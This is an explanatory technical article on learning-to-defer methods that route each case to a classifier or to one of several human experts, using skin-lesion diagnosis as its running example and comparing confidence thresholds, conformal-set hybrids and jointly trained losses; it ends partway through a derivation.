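# Deferral policies that choose among several human experts

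## The problem of routing cases among a model and several experts

A deferral policy is a rule that decides, for each case, whether a machine-learning model or a person gives the answer. Such policies are useful in hospitals and on online platforms, where a model can read many chest X-rays or filter the plainly abusive posts, but people do better on some of the remaining cases. When several people are available, the policy must also choose whom to ask, and they differ in specialty, accuracy and the cost of their time. Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that trains such policies from data, including records of people's past answers.

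Suppose a service identifies the type of skin lesion shown in a photograph. It has a classifier (a model that can answer by itself) and three dermatologists. One works mainly on pigmented lesions such as moles and most melanomas, one is a generalist, and one specialises in skin cancers without pigment. The part of the system that directs cases is called the router. For each photograph, it either lets the classifier answer or sends the photograph to one of the dermatologists. It has to choose before any dermatologist has looked at the photograph, and the service returns the resulting answer as its own.

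### The data and the system's error

Let $x$ be the case (here the photograph), $y$ its true label, and $m_j$ the answer of expert $j$, where $j$ runs from 1 to $J$. In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023) train on records of the form $(x, y, m_1, \dots, m_J)$. In our example, a record would contain a photograph, the correct diagnosis, and the diagnosis each of the three dermatologists gave. The true label often comes from people too. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a chest X-ray whose true label is the consensus of three or more radiologists, while $m$ is the reading of a single radiologist who took no part in that consensus.

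The classifier $h$ turns a case into a label. The router $r$ turns a case into a number from 0 to $J$, where 0 means that the classifier answers and $j$ means that expert $j$ does. (Many papers call the router a rejector, a name left over from older work.) On one record, the system's error is

$$\ell = \mathbf{1}[r(x)=0]\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y] + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf{1}[r(x)=j]\,\mathbf{1}[m_j\neq y],$$

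where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The formula looks heavier than it is. The router picks one party, and the system scores 1 if that party is wrong. Averaged over all cases this gives the system error, and one minus the system error is the system accuracy.

### The optimal rule

Two families of probabilities settle what the router should do. The class probability $\eta_k(x)$ is the probability that the true label is $k$, given the case $x$. The expert accuracy $\alpha_j(x)$ is the probability that expert $j$ is right on cases like $x$. For any single case, then, the chance of an error is

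$$1-\eta_k(x) \quad\text{if the classifier answers } k,$$
$$1-\alpha_j(x) \quad\text{if expert } j \text{ answers.}$$

The system error is the average of these chances over all cases, and the router can choose afresh at every $x$, so the average is smallest when every case gets its own smallest entry. That gives the optimal rule, here in the form that Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, use:

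$$r^*(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \max_k \eta_k(x)\ \ge\ \max_j \alpha_j(x),\\ \arg\max_j \alpha_j(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The classifier answers when its largest class probability, $\max_k \eta_k(x)$, is at least as high as the best expert's accuracy on that case. Otherwise the case goes to that expert. Ties can go either way without changing the error. This rule assumes the best possible classifier. If the classifier is fixed and imperfect, $\max_k \eta_k(x)$ is replaced by the probability that the classifier's answer is correct.

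Montreuil and colleagues point out that class probabilities and expert accuracies differ in a way that causes a good deal of trouble in training. The class probabilities for a case must add up to one because exactly one label is true, but the experts' accuracies need not. On a mole that is easy to diagnose, for example, each of the three dermatologists may be 95% likely to be right.

If consulting expert $j$ has a cost $c_j$, the second line of the derivation becomes $1-\alpha_j(x)+c_j$, and the router compares $\alpha_j(x)-c_j$ instead of $\alpha_j(x)$. The cost must be in the same unit as the errors, so $c_j = 0.05$ means that one consultation counts as a twentieth of a wrong diagnosis. As Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *When More Experts Hurt*, a router with a single expert defers only if the expert's accuracy exceeds the classifier's by at least the cost. The gain from deferral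 is the best expert's accuracy at $x$, minus any consultation cost, minus the classifier's probability of being right. The optimal router defers when this gain is positive.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) lets each expert's consultation fee vary by case and limits the router's choice of experts to those available for that case. The task is to predict a number, so squared error replaces the count of mistakes, but the router still looks for the option with the lowest expected cost.

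Under the optimal rule, adding an expert to the pool can never make performance worse because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the maximum over a larger set is at least the maximum over a smaller one. Trained systems only approximate this rule, so they don't have the same guarantee.

### One photograph, four options

Suppose a photograph shows a dark, uneven lesion, and the class probabilities are 0.55 for melanoma, 0.30 for a benign mole and 0.15 for a benign keratosis. The classifier would predict melanoma and be right in 55% of such cases. The dermatologists' figures and costs are invented.

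| Who answers | Probability of being right | Cost of asking | Probability less cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Pigmented-lesion specialist | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Generalist | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Specialist in non-pigmented cancers | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

If asking were free, the photograph would go to the pigmented-lesion specialist, with a gain of 0.30 over the classifier. With the costs in the table, it goes to the generalist, and the gain after costs is 0.17. The service accepts 74% accuracy on such cases instead of 85% purely because of the cost it assigned to the specialist's time. If that cost were below 0.13, she would get the case. The comparison does not use overall track records, so the third dermatologist could have the best average of the three and still be the wrong choice for this lesion.

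A lesion without pigment might come in during a week when the third dermatologist is on leave. The classifier is right on half of such cases, and the other two dermatologists are right on 45% and 41%. The classifier should answer, however unsure it is. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes almost the same situation, with a hypothetical model that is bad at detecting melanoma without pigment and a doctor who is worse. The paper uses this example to argue that a model's doubt alone is a poor reason to hand over a case.

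### How a person can beat the best classifier

It may seem odd that $\alpha_j(x)$ can exceed $\max_k \eta_k(x)$ at all, given that no classifier working from $x$ can be right more often than the largest class probability allows. For a person who sees only $x$ it cannot. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, write the accuracy of such a person as

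$$\alpha_j(x)=\sum_k \eta_k(x)\,\Pr(m_j=k\mid x),$$

which is a weighted average of the class probabilities, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. To do better, the dermatologist needs information that the photograph lacks, such as the patient's history or the feel of the lesion. Real classifiers fall short of the ideal, though, so in practice a person can also win just by being better at reading the photograph.

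The router doesn't have the expert's extra information either, so it can only use her accuracy averaged over everything it can't see. Suppose the classifier is right 75% of the time on some kind of lesion. A dermatologist is right 95% of the time when the patient's history is informative and 45% when it isn't, and the two situations are equally common. Her average is 70%, so the router never sends her these cases and the system stays at 75%. If the router's input included whether each history was informative, it could send her only the cases where it was, and the system would reach 85%. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this gap closes only if the hidden information never changes whether the expert is more accurate than the classifier. The optimal rule is therefore optimal only among policies that decide from $x$, and more training data of the same kind will not remove this limit.

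### Why nobody can simply apply the rule

The rule needs $\eta$ and $\alpha$, but the service has neither. It has only a record of individual outcomes, such as whether the generalist was right about a particular photograph, so it has to estimate the probabilities with a model fitted to such records.

Models of this kind learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient descent can't be used to skip the probabilities and directly minimize the number of errors the classifier and router make on the training data, because the error count provides no direction for these shifts. The count stays the same after most tiny shifts and jumps when a decision flips.

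Mozannar and colleagues showed that finding a good classifier and router together is computationally hard even in the simplest version of the problem, with two labels, one expert, and a classifier and router that each split the cases with a flat boundary. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a pair with error even slightly below one half, the error rate of coin-tossing, even when some pair is guaranteed to make no errors. (The proof assumes that the complexity classes NP and RP differ, as most computer scientists believe.) Without deferral, linear programming solves the corresponding problem efficiently. The proof uses an expert who always answers 0. The system then answers 1 only where the router keeps the case and the classifier answers 1, so finding a good pair would amount to learning the intersection of two half-spaces, a problem already known to be hard. The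 same paper gives an exact method based on integer programming, but it is practical only for problems of moderate size.

Most work therefore trains on a surrogate loss, a smooth objective that stands in for the error count. A familiar example from ordinary classification is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. Raising that probability from 0.6 to 0.7 does not change the error count but lowers the log loss from 0.51 to 0.36, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow.

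The smooth objective might have its minimum in the wrong place. A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it yields the optimal policy, given unlimited data and a rich enough model. Verma and colleagues state this formally: for any data distribution and any tolerance, getting close enough to the lowest possible surrogate loss brings the error within that tolerance of the lowest possible error. Both conditions matter. Linear models are far from rich, and in a synthetic test where a perfect pair of linear models existed, Mozannar and colleagues found that none of the earlier methods, including the consistent ones, produced a good pair.

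Estimates of a dermatologist's accuracy are calibrated if they match how often she is right, so that she is right in 70% of the cases where the estimate is 70%. Verma and colleagues consider these estimates crucial for deferring correctly and for telling users what the system assumes about its experts. Papers also use the term "calibrated surrogate", which refers instead to a technical property of a loss, close to consistency.

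Calibration alone is a weak requirement, however. If the generalist is right on 80% of all cases, an estimate of 80% for every photograph is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide which photographs to send her. Nalisnick and colleagues specify that, for one expert, the estimates must be calibrated within groups of cases fine enough to separate those where the expert is better from those where the classifier is. They also note that the more finely a person's skill varies from case to case, the more information the router needs about it, and a router with enough information might not need the person.

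### From rejection to a pool of experts

Letting a model decline to answer is a much older idea than learning to defer. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces it to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Rejecting a case carries a fixed penalty $c$, and the best policy is to answer only when the largest class probability is at least $1-c$. The optimal rule above reduces to this policy if there is one expert, who is always right, and asking that expert carries the penalty $c$. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) makes the same connection for a first model that hands cases to a second one assumed to be perfect. A fixed threshold on the model's uncertainty can fail when the accuracy of whoever takes over varies from case to case.

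Madras and colleagues introduced the name "learning to defer" for the version that accounts for how the outside decision-maker's loss varies from case to case. They proved that rejection learning is the special case in which this loss is constant. They trained the model on the output of the whole system, treating the decision-maker as a fixed black box. Because real decision data were hard to get, they simulated three decision-makers for their experiments, one accurate, one heavily biased, and one inconsistent across subgroups.

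Their method lacked a guarantee that training would lead to the optimal policy. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, provided that guarantee with the first consistent surrogate loss for one expert and any number of labels. They treated "defer" as an extra label the model can choose, and trained the classifier and router together so that the classifier could concentrate on cases where the expert is weak. Much of the later work builds on this technique.

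The work described so far assumed one fixed expert. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, objected that most real pipelines have several people, each with their own domain, biases and consultation cost. They trained a system that could pick one of these people or a committee. They also collected crowdsourced labels for offensive-language posts and recorded which worker gave each label, which is necessary for estimating an individual's accuracy. Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams*, routed each case to the classifier or to one of several people. They tested this on simulated experts and on medical data annotated by multiple radiologists. Their system was more accurate than either the classifier or the best single expert.

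Verma and colleagues then proved that the training objective of that system is inconsistent, and gave the first two consistent losses for several experts. The target has changed little since then. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), which covers experts whose behaviour changes over time, still starts from the comparison between the expert's accuracy and the largest class probability.

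## Whether one uncertainty threshold can route cases

The simplest router follows Chow's rejection rule and sends a case to a person whenever the classifier's confidence (its largest class probability) falls below a fixed cutoff. This adds little computation, because any trained classifier already produces that probability, and it needs no record of the experts' past answers. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* notes that the rule often performs as well as methods that change how the model is trained.

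A threshold on the classifier's uncertainty can determine whether to defer a case, but not which expert should receive it. In the service with three dermatologists, it could flag a dark, uneven lesion as doubtful, but a separate method would have to choose the dermatologist. The gain from deferring also depends on how likely the expert is to be correct, which the threshold does not take into account.

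### When ranking by confidence is enough

Take a single expert first. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the classifier's answer is right and $\alpha(x)$ the expert's accuracy. The optimal rule defers when $\alpha(x)-p(x)$ exceeds the cost of asking, and the threshold rule defers when $p(x)$ is below some cutoff. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* compares the two by their deferral curves, which plot system accuracy against the deferral rate as the cutoff moves. The paper proves that the curves coincide if, for every pair of cases $x$ and $x'$,

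$$p(x)\le p(x') \iff p(x)-\alpha(x)\ \le\ p(x')-\alpha(x').$$

For a threshold on the classifier's confidence to be as accurate as a threshold on its advantage over the expert, both measures must rank the cases in the same order. To defer a quarter of the cases, each rule takes the bottom quarter of its own ranking. If the rankings match, the two rules defer the same cases and so reach the same accuracy.

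The condition holds whenever the expert's accuracy is constant, as with an expert who is always right, because subtracting the same number from every $p(x)$ doesn't change their order. The paper tested something close to this on handwritten digits, using a tiny first network and a highly accurate second one as the expert, and the confidence threshold was competitive with learned rules.

A single threshold can also work when the expert's accuracy varies, as long as it falls more slowly than the classifier's on harder cases. Suppose the classifier is right on 95%, 70% and 50% of easy, middling and hard lesions, and a dermatologist on 97%, 90% and 80%. The classifier's accuracy minus the dermatologist's is then −0.02, −0.20 and −0.30. This difference falls as the classifier's confidence falls, so routing by a confidence threshold loses no accuracy.

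Matching orders guarantee that the threshold is optimal at every deferral rate. But if a service has one fixed consultation cost, the optimal rule implies that it only needs a cutoff with all the cases worth deferring below it and all the others above it.

The discussion so far concerns the true probability that the classifier is right, but a network outputs only an estimate. If the network is uniformly overconfident, the service can compensate by moving the cutoff, because a threshold depends only on the order of the cases. Overconfidence on only some kinds of case changes that order, and no cutoff can correct the change.

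The same paper also calculates the loss from a wrong decision, which is the difference between the two parties' accuracies on that case, adjusted for the consultation cost. Mistakes near the break-even point therefore lose almost nothing, which may partly explain why such a crude rule does well so often.

### Specialists, noisy labels and shifted data

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* describes three situations in which ranking cases by the classifier's uncertainty differs from ranking them by how much deferral would help. The clearest involves a specialist who is nearly always right on one group of cases and close to guessing on the rest. An uncertainty threshold also sends her the classifier's doubtful cases from outside that group, which is the same mistake as deferring the lesion without pigment in the earlier example.

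Label noise causes a different problem. If the recorded labels for some kinds of case are random, the classifier and the expert both score at chance on them, so consulting the expert doesn't improve accuracy. But the classifier's confidence is lowest on exactly these cases, so they go to the expert first and use up her time. A clinical example would be a lesion that no one can diagnose from its photograph.

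Under distribution shift, the cases in use differ from those in training. If a disease was rare in the training data, a network's confidence scores may be accurate on that data but misleading in a clinic where the disease is common. An uncertainty threshold can then route cases badly even when the expert is good, because the network's confidence no longer matches its chance of being right.

### Experiments with artificial specialists

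The researchers tested all three situations, using neural networks as both the classifier and the expert. For the specialist test, the classifier was a small network trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The expert was a larger network trained on every dog image, covering 119 of the classes, and on a varying share of the other images.

The threshold was compared with a learned rule, a small network that takes the classifier's output probabilities and predicts how much better the expert would do than the classifier. In one version, the training target is 1 when only the expert is right, −1 when only the classifier is right, and 0 otherwise. Other versions use the expert's own probabilities, which people don't normally supply, so only the first version works with human experts.

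When the larger network had trained on everything, the learned rules improved little or not at all on the threshold. They outperformed it as the network became more specialized in dogs. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* and reported exact accuracies. The classifier alone scores 67.57%. The learned rule in the table is the one trained on right and wrong answers.

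| Share of non-dog images in the expert's training | Expert alone | Threshold, 25% deferred | Learned rule, 25% deferred | Threshold, 50% deferred | Learned rule, 50% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70.79 | 70.01 | 70.17 | 70.92 | 71.01 |
| 4% | 43.07 | 63.69 | 66.12 | 56.87 | 61.23 |
| 2% | 34.10 | 62.94 | 65.42 | 54.44 | 58.57 |

The gap is about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points with a generalist expert and 2 to 4.5 points with a specialist. At a 75% deferral rate with the 4% specialist, the threshold scored 48.28%, below the 49.20% that random deferral would reach.

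Every deferral figure in the specialist rows is below the classifier's accuracy alone. Dogs make up about 12% of the images, so a rule forced to defer 25% must send many other images to a network that gets only 38% of them right. The comparison therefore measures how well each rule limits the loss of accuracy. Soen and colleagues' figures for non-dog images imply that the 4% specialist is right on roughly 79% of dogs and the classifier on 71%. Deferring all the dogs and no other images would add a little under one percentage point to the system's accuracy.

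*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* tested label noise by assigning random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The learned rules were more accurate than the threshold over a wide range of deferral rates because they did not defer the hopeless cases. The paper tested distribution shift by training on 500 images each for some classes and 50 each for the others, then using a balanced test set. The larger network did better on the rare classes, and the rule trained on right and wrong answers learned to send it images from those classes. On the standard versions of the data, the threshold was again about as good as the other rules.

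Learned rules can also fail. When the specialist's training included 8% of the non-dog images, its strengths were harder to predict, and the learned rule overfitted even though it had only two small hidden layers. Soen and colleagues saw the same rule fail badly with a specialist on images of tissue slides. If nothing in the input predicts where the expert errs, the best estimate of her accuracy is a constant, and comparing the model's confidence with that constant is the same as using a confidence threshold.

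The experts in these tests are all networks, and the researchers made the specialists by withholding training images, so we can infer little about dermatologists from the size of the gaps. But a gap does open as the expert's accuracy becomes less even, as the ranking condition predicts.

### The condition for a pool of experts

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* states the ranking condition for one classifier and one expert. Combining this condition with the optimal rule for a pool gives one for $J$ experts, though the combination is an inference and not a theorem in the paper. Suppose every deferred case goes to the expert with the highest accuracy after costs, and write

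$$A(x)=\max_j\,[\alpha_j(x)-c_j].$$

For deciding whether to defer, the pool is now equivalent to a single expert with net accuracy $A(x)$, so a confidence threshold suffices if $p(x)$ and $p(x)-A(x)$ rank the cases in the same order. If the choice of expert is imperfect, the condition must use the net accuracy of the expert who gets the case instead of $A(x)$. If this condition holds, a confidence threshold is the best deferral rule for that way of choosing experts, but choosing experts better could still improve the system.

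Suppose three dermatologists are each 90% accurate on their own third of the lesions and 50% accurate on the rest. An uncertainty threshold can fail badly when only one of them is available. When all three are available and each lesion goes to the right person, the pool is 90% accurate on every third, so the threshold is optimal. Nearly all the difficulty is then in choosing the right dermatologist, since picking one at random would give 63% accuracy.

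### Three kinds of lesion and two dermatologists

Suppose two dermatologists are on duty and three kinds of lesion are equally common. The figures are invented, and the example assumes no penalty for consulting a dermatologist.

| Kind of lesion | Classifier | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Gain from deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 |

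Only kind B is worth deferring, and it should go to expert 1. The classifier is least accurate on kind C, but both dermatologists are even less accurate on it. Because the classifier's confidence is lower on C (0.65) than on B (0.70), any confidence threshold that defers B also defers C.

| Policy | Deferral rate | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 0 | 0.767 |
| Threshold, defer C to the better expert | 1/3 | 0.750 |
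| Threshold, defer B and C to the better expert for each | 2/3 | 0.823 |
| Defer everything to the better expert for each | 1 | 0.807 |
| Threshold, defer B and C to a random expert | 2/3 | 0.762 |
| Optimal, defer B to expert 1 | 1/3 | 0.840 |

Even with a perfect choice of expert, the best threshold scores 0.823. This is 0.017 below the optimal policy, because the threshold scores 0.05 lower on a third of the cases. It also takes up twice as much of the dermatologists' time. If each consultation counted as a twentieth of an error, the threshold would score 0.790 and the optimal policy 0.823.

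A service that could defer only a third of its cases would do worse with the threshold than with no deferral. It would use every consultation on kind C and score 0.750, while the optimal policy scores 0.840 with the same number of consultations.

Choosing the expert matters more than the cutoff in this example. If B and C go to a random dermatologist, such as whoever is free, accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.76 on B and from 0.60 to 0.575 on C. The system then scores 0.762, slightly below the classifier alone, even though it consults a dermatologist on two of every three cases.

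### One threshold on the gain

A single threshold restores the optimum if it applies to the gain from deferral rather than to the classifier's uncertainty. The gains are −0.05, 0.22 and −0.05, so any cutoff between −0.05 and 0.22 defers only kind B and gives 0.840.

The cutoff can also control how often the system defers. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* shows that, under mild conditions, the best rule under any cap on the deferral rate is also the optimal rule for some fixed penalty on deferring. A service can therefore raise the cutoff on the gain until the number of deferred cases is acceptable. Soen and colleagues give a rule that works for any measure of loss, which is to defer when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the deferral penalty. This form would suit a clinic that counts a missed melanoma as far worse than a false alarm.

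In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for language models that carry out multi-step tasks. They separate how likely a run is to fail from whether an intervention would change the outcome.

The gain from deferring is harder to estimate than the model's confidence, because it depends on every expert's accuracy on the case at hand. A simpler compromise uses uncertainty to decide whether to defer, and the experts' records only to decide who gets the case. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) built such a hybrid in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, using sets of plausible labels to link the two decisions.

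### Sets of plausible labels

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) describes a procedure that starts from a calibration set of $l$ cases with known labels. Each case's score is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label, so a score near 1 means the classifier was badly wrong.

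The cutoff $q$ is then the $\lceil (l+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$-th smallest score, where $\varepsilon$ is the chosen tolerated miss rate. With $l=1{,}000$ calibration cases and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is the 901st smallest. For a new case, the prediction set contains every label whose score, one minus its probability, is at most $q$.

Suppose $q$ is 0.80, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.20 to enter the set. The photograph from the earlier example, with 0.55 for melanoma, 0.30 for a benign mole and 0.15 for a benign keratosis, gets the set {melanoma, mole}. A photograph with 0.93 for a benign mole gets the set {mole}.

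The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, though a poor classifier produces larger sets. It requires the calibration cases and the new ones to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so sets with a 90% guarantee can still miss the true label far more than 10% of the time on some rare kind of lesion.

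### Choosing the expert who can separate the remaining labels

The hybrid of Bary and colleagues works as follows.

1. Compute the prediction set for the new case.
2. If it contains exactly one label, return that label as the system's answer.
3. If it contains several, go through each expert's past answers and keep only those where both the true label and the expert's answer are in the set.
4. Compute the share of these answers that are right, and send the case to the expert with the highest share.

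The paper calls this share the expert's segregativity. An expert with no answers left after step 3 gets a score of zero. Ties are common because the records are short, and the service can break them by overall accuracy or by cost.

A confusion matrix shows how this can differ from picking the most accurate person. It counts how often an expert gave each answer for each true label. In this invented example, the generalist and the pigmented-lesion specialist each labelled 20 photographs of each kind. Each cell lists the number of melanoma, mole and keratosis answers, in that order.

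| True label | Generalist | Pigmented-lesion specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 14, 5, 1 | 17, 2, 1 |
| Mole | 5, 14, 1 | 2, 17, 1 |
| Keratosis | 1, 1, 18 | 6, 6, 8 |

Overall, the generalist is right on 46 of 60 photographs (77%) and the specialist on 42 (70%). For the set {melanoma, mole}, only the first two rows and the first two answers count, which leaves 38 answers from each expert. The generalist has 28 of these right (74%) and the specialist 34 (89%), so the photograph goes to the specialist. If the set contained all three labels, it would go to the generalist. Small sets therefore tend to favour specialists and large sets generalists, and nobody has to label staff as specialists or generalists.

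The score ignores how likely each label in the set is. It also drops answers outside the set, so it can overstate the accuracy of an expert who is free to give them. For example, someone who called half of all melanomas and half of all moles keratoses, but never confused melanomas with moles, would score 100% on {melanoma, mole} despite being right about only half of these cases.

A set can also be empty if no label reaches the cutoff. With the score described above, this happens on very ambiguous cases, and the system sends them to the expert with the best overall record. Bary and colleagues also tried scores based on cumulative probability. With those, an empty set usually means the classifier is extremely confident, so the system accepts its answer.

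Paat and Shen also restrict confusion matrices to the labels in a conformal set, but their method uses each expert's initial answer to select a group of experts and then combines their opinions. The hybrid picks one person before anyone has looked at the case.

### The hybrid still defers by uncertainty

Whether the hybrid defers a case depends only on the classifier's probabilities and one cutoff. With the score in the recipe above, a set contains two or more labels exactly when the second-largest probability reaches $1-q$. Bary and colleagues choose $\varepsilon$ by testing the whole system on cases that the experts have answered, so the experts' records affect the cutoff but not the order in which cases cross it.

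The ranking problem therefore remains. In the example with three kinds of lesion, if the classifier's probabilities are more evenly spread on kind C than on kind B, the hybrid can't defer B without also deferring C, and it can score at most 0.823. A natural fix would be to set a threshold on the gain from deferring, by checking whether the chosen expert is likely to beat the classifier on a case before sending it out.

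The tolerated miss rate trades accuracy against the experts' time. When the rate is near zero, the sets contain most of the labels, so nearly every case goes to an expert and accuracy approaches that of the best single expert. With the cumulative scores, raising the rate sends more cases to the classifier, until the system is no better than the classifier alone. Bary and colleagues found an intermediate range where the system was more accurate than either the best expert or the classifier. With the simpler score, a high miss rate produces many empty sets, and the deferral rate rises again.

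### Results against learned policies

Bary and colleagues compared the hybrid with the learned policies of Hemmer and colleagues and of Verma and colleagues on two image datasets. CIFAR-10H adds many people's labels to small photographs in ten classes, and HAM10000 contains 10,000 skin-lesion images in seven classes. The researchers used three network designs as the classifier and repeated each test five times. The table gives results for ResNet-18, with the stronger pre-trained version of Verma and colleagues' policy. The best single expert is the one who performed best in hindsight.

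| Data and policy | Accuracy (%) | Deferral rate | Labels per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H: classifier alone | 91.68 | 0 | none |
| CIFAR-10H: best single expert | 98.95 | 1.00 | none |
| CIFAR-10H: Hemmer and colleagues, pre-trained | 98.68 | 1.00 | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-10H: Verma and colleagues, pre-trained | 99.62 | 1.00 | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-10H: hybrid | 99.22 | 0.49 | 1,500 |
| HAM10000: classifier alone | 81.15 | 0 | none |
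| HAM10000: best single expert | 80.58 | 1.00 | none |
| HAM10000: Hemmer and colleagues, pre-trained | 85.39 | 0.26 | 8,000 |
| HAM10000: Verma and colleagues, pre-trained | 89.15 | 0.15 | 8,000 |
| HAM10000: hybrid | 89.58 | 0.39 | 840 |

On CIFAR-10H, the hybrid's accuracy was on average 0.29 percentage points below that of the best learned policy, with 3% of the expert labels. All the learned policies sent every image to a person, because the experts were better than the classifier and deferring carried no penalty. Their accuracy therefore reflects only the choice of person. The hybrid deferred between 49% and 64% of the images, depending on the classifier.

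On HAM10000, the hybrid had the highest accuracy with two of the three classifiers and came second with the third. With ResNet-18, it beat the pre-trained policy of Verma and colleagues by 0.43 points, but its own results had a standard deviation of 0.87 points between runs. It also deferred 32% to 39% of the images, while the pre-trained policy deferred 7% to 15%. Bary and colleagues attribute this difference to the classifiers. The pre-trained policy's classifier had another 50 passes of training over the data, which raised its own accuracy by about four to five points. The test therefore compares two whole systems and can't isolate how well each one decides when to defer.

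The label counts include everything the hybrid needed from each expert. On CIFAR-10H, it used 800 answers (80 per class) to estimate the confusion matrix and 700 more to choose the miss rate and the type of score. On HAM10000, it used 140 and 700. Setting up the hybrid on CIFAR-10H with ResNet-18 took about 12 seconds, compared with about 29 minutes for the pre-trained policy of Verma and colleagues. Adding a new expert requires her answers to the assessment cases but no retraining.

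Bary and colleagues estimated the crossover point at which a learned policy begins to beat the hybrid reliably. They retrained the policy of Verma and colleagues on 2,000 to 50,000 CIFAR-10H labels per expert and fitted a curve to the difference in accuracy. The estimated crossover is between 11,407 and 17,678 labels per expert if the policy's classifier is pre-trained, and between 17,196 and 25,879 if it is not. The paper's headline reduction of up to 91.3% in labels comes from comparing the hybrid's 1,500 labels with 17,196, the low estimate without pre-training. Using the low estimate with pre-training, the reduction is 87%. On HAM10000, the learned policies had not reached the crossover point even with all 8,000 labels.

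The way the experts' answers were generated favours the hybrid, whose selector treats an expert as equally good on every case with the same true label. On CIFAR-10H, people had labelled only the test images, so Bary and colleagues generated the experts' answers for the training images by sampling from class-level confusion rates. Those 50,000 answers per expert reflect how often people mistake cats for something else, but not which pictures of cats a person finds hard. A ten-by-ten table can hold all of this information, and 800 answers are enough to estimate the table fairly well. The nine HAM10000 experts were also synthetic, with accuracies from 14% to 80%.

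Bary and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and note that a learned policy can pick up finer differences, such as an annotator's skill with a particular dialect in hate-speech detection. They still conclude from their results that variation within a class is not a limiting factor in many practical scenarios. Their data can't support this conclusion because the experts' training answers on CIFAR-10H contained no such variation. With real dermatologists who differ in how well they read cases such as early melanomas or blurred photographs, a learned policy would have more to gain from its extra labels, and the crossover could come much sooner.

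## Loss functions that train the model and the router together

Bary and colleagues tested their hybrid against learned policies that each train a classifier and a router on the same records. The policies differ in their losses. Hemmer and colleagues combine the answers of the classifier and all the experts into one prediction and compute the loss on that prediction. Verma and colleagues add a class for each expert, meaning "defer to this expert", and train one model to choose among the labels and the experts. Most later losses for several experts follow the second approach.

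### Blending the team's answers

Hemmer and colleagues adapted the mixture of experts, an older method that trains several networks together with a gating network that learns how much to rely on each. In their version, human experts replace all but one of the networks, and the humans' recorded answers stay fixed during training.

For each case, the router gives the classifier a weight $w_0$ and each expert a weight $w_j$. The weights are positive and add up to one. If the classifier gives label $k$ the probability $p_k(x)$, the team's probability for that label is

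$$P_{\text{team}}(k\mid x)=w_0(x)\,p_k(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{J}w_j(x)\,\mathbf{1}[m_j=k].$$

The loss on a record is $-\log P_{\text{team}}(y\mid x)$, the log loss of the blended prediction. Suppose the classifier has weight 0.5 and gives the true label a probability of 0.6. One dermatologist has weight 0.3 and is right, and another has weight 0.2 and is wrong. The team's probability for the true label is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6, and the loss is 0.51.

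Training can lower this loss by shifting weight to whoever was right or by improving the classifier. When a heavily weighted expert is already right, improving the classifier barely changes the loss, so the classifier learns mostly from the other cases.

When deployed, the system picks the party with the largest weight. It can't blend the answers because no expert has looked at the case yet.

### Why the largest weight can belong to the wrong party

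Verma and colleagues set out to prove that this objective is inconsistent. Their proof uses a single case with two possible labels and an expert who is always right. They set the expert's weight just below one half and let the classifier always answer 0. The system then never defers, and it is wrong whenever the label is 1. They argue that the loss can still be arbitrarily close to its minimum of zero.

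The printed proof has a gap. It reverses an inequality, and it makes the loss small only by making label 1 rare, which also makes the system's error small. A proof of inconsistency needs one fixed distribution on which the error stays too high while the loss approaches its minimum.

The conclusion is still correct, as a short calculation with an imperfect expert confirms. Suppose two labels are equally likely for some kind of lesion, and a dermatologist is right with probability $a$ whichever label is true. The best the classifier can do is give each label a probability of 0.5. If the dermatologist has weight $w$, the expected loss is

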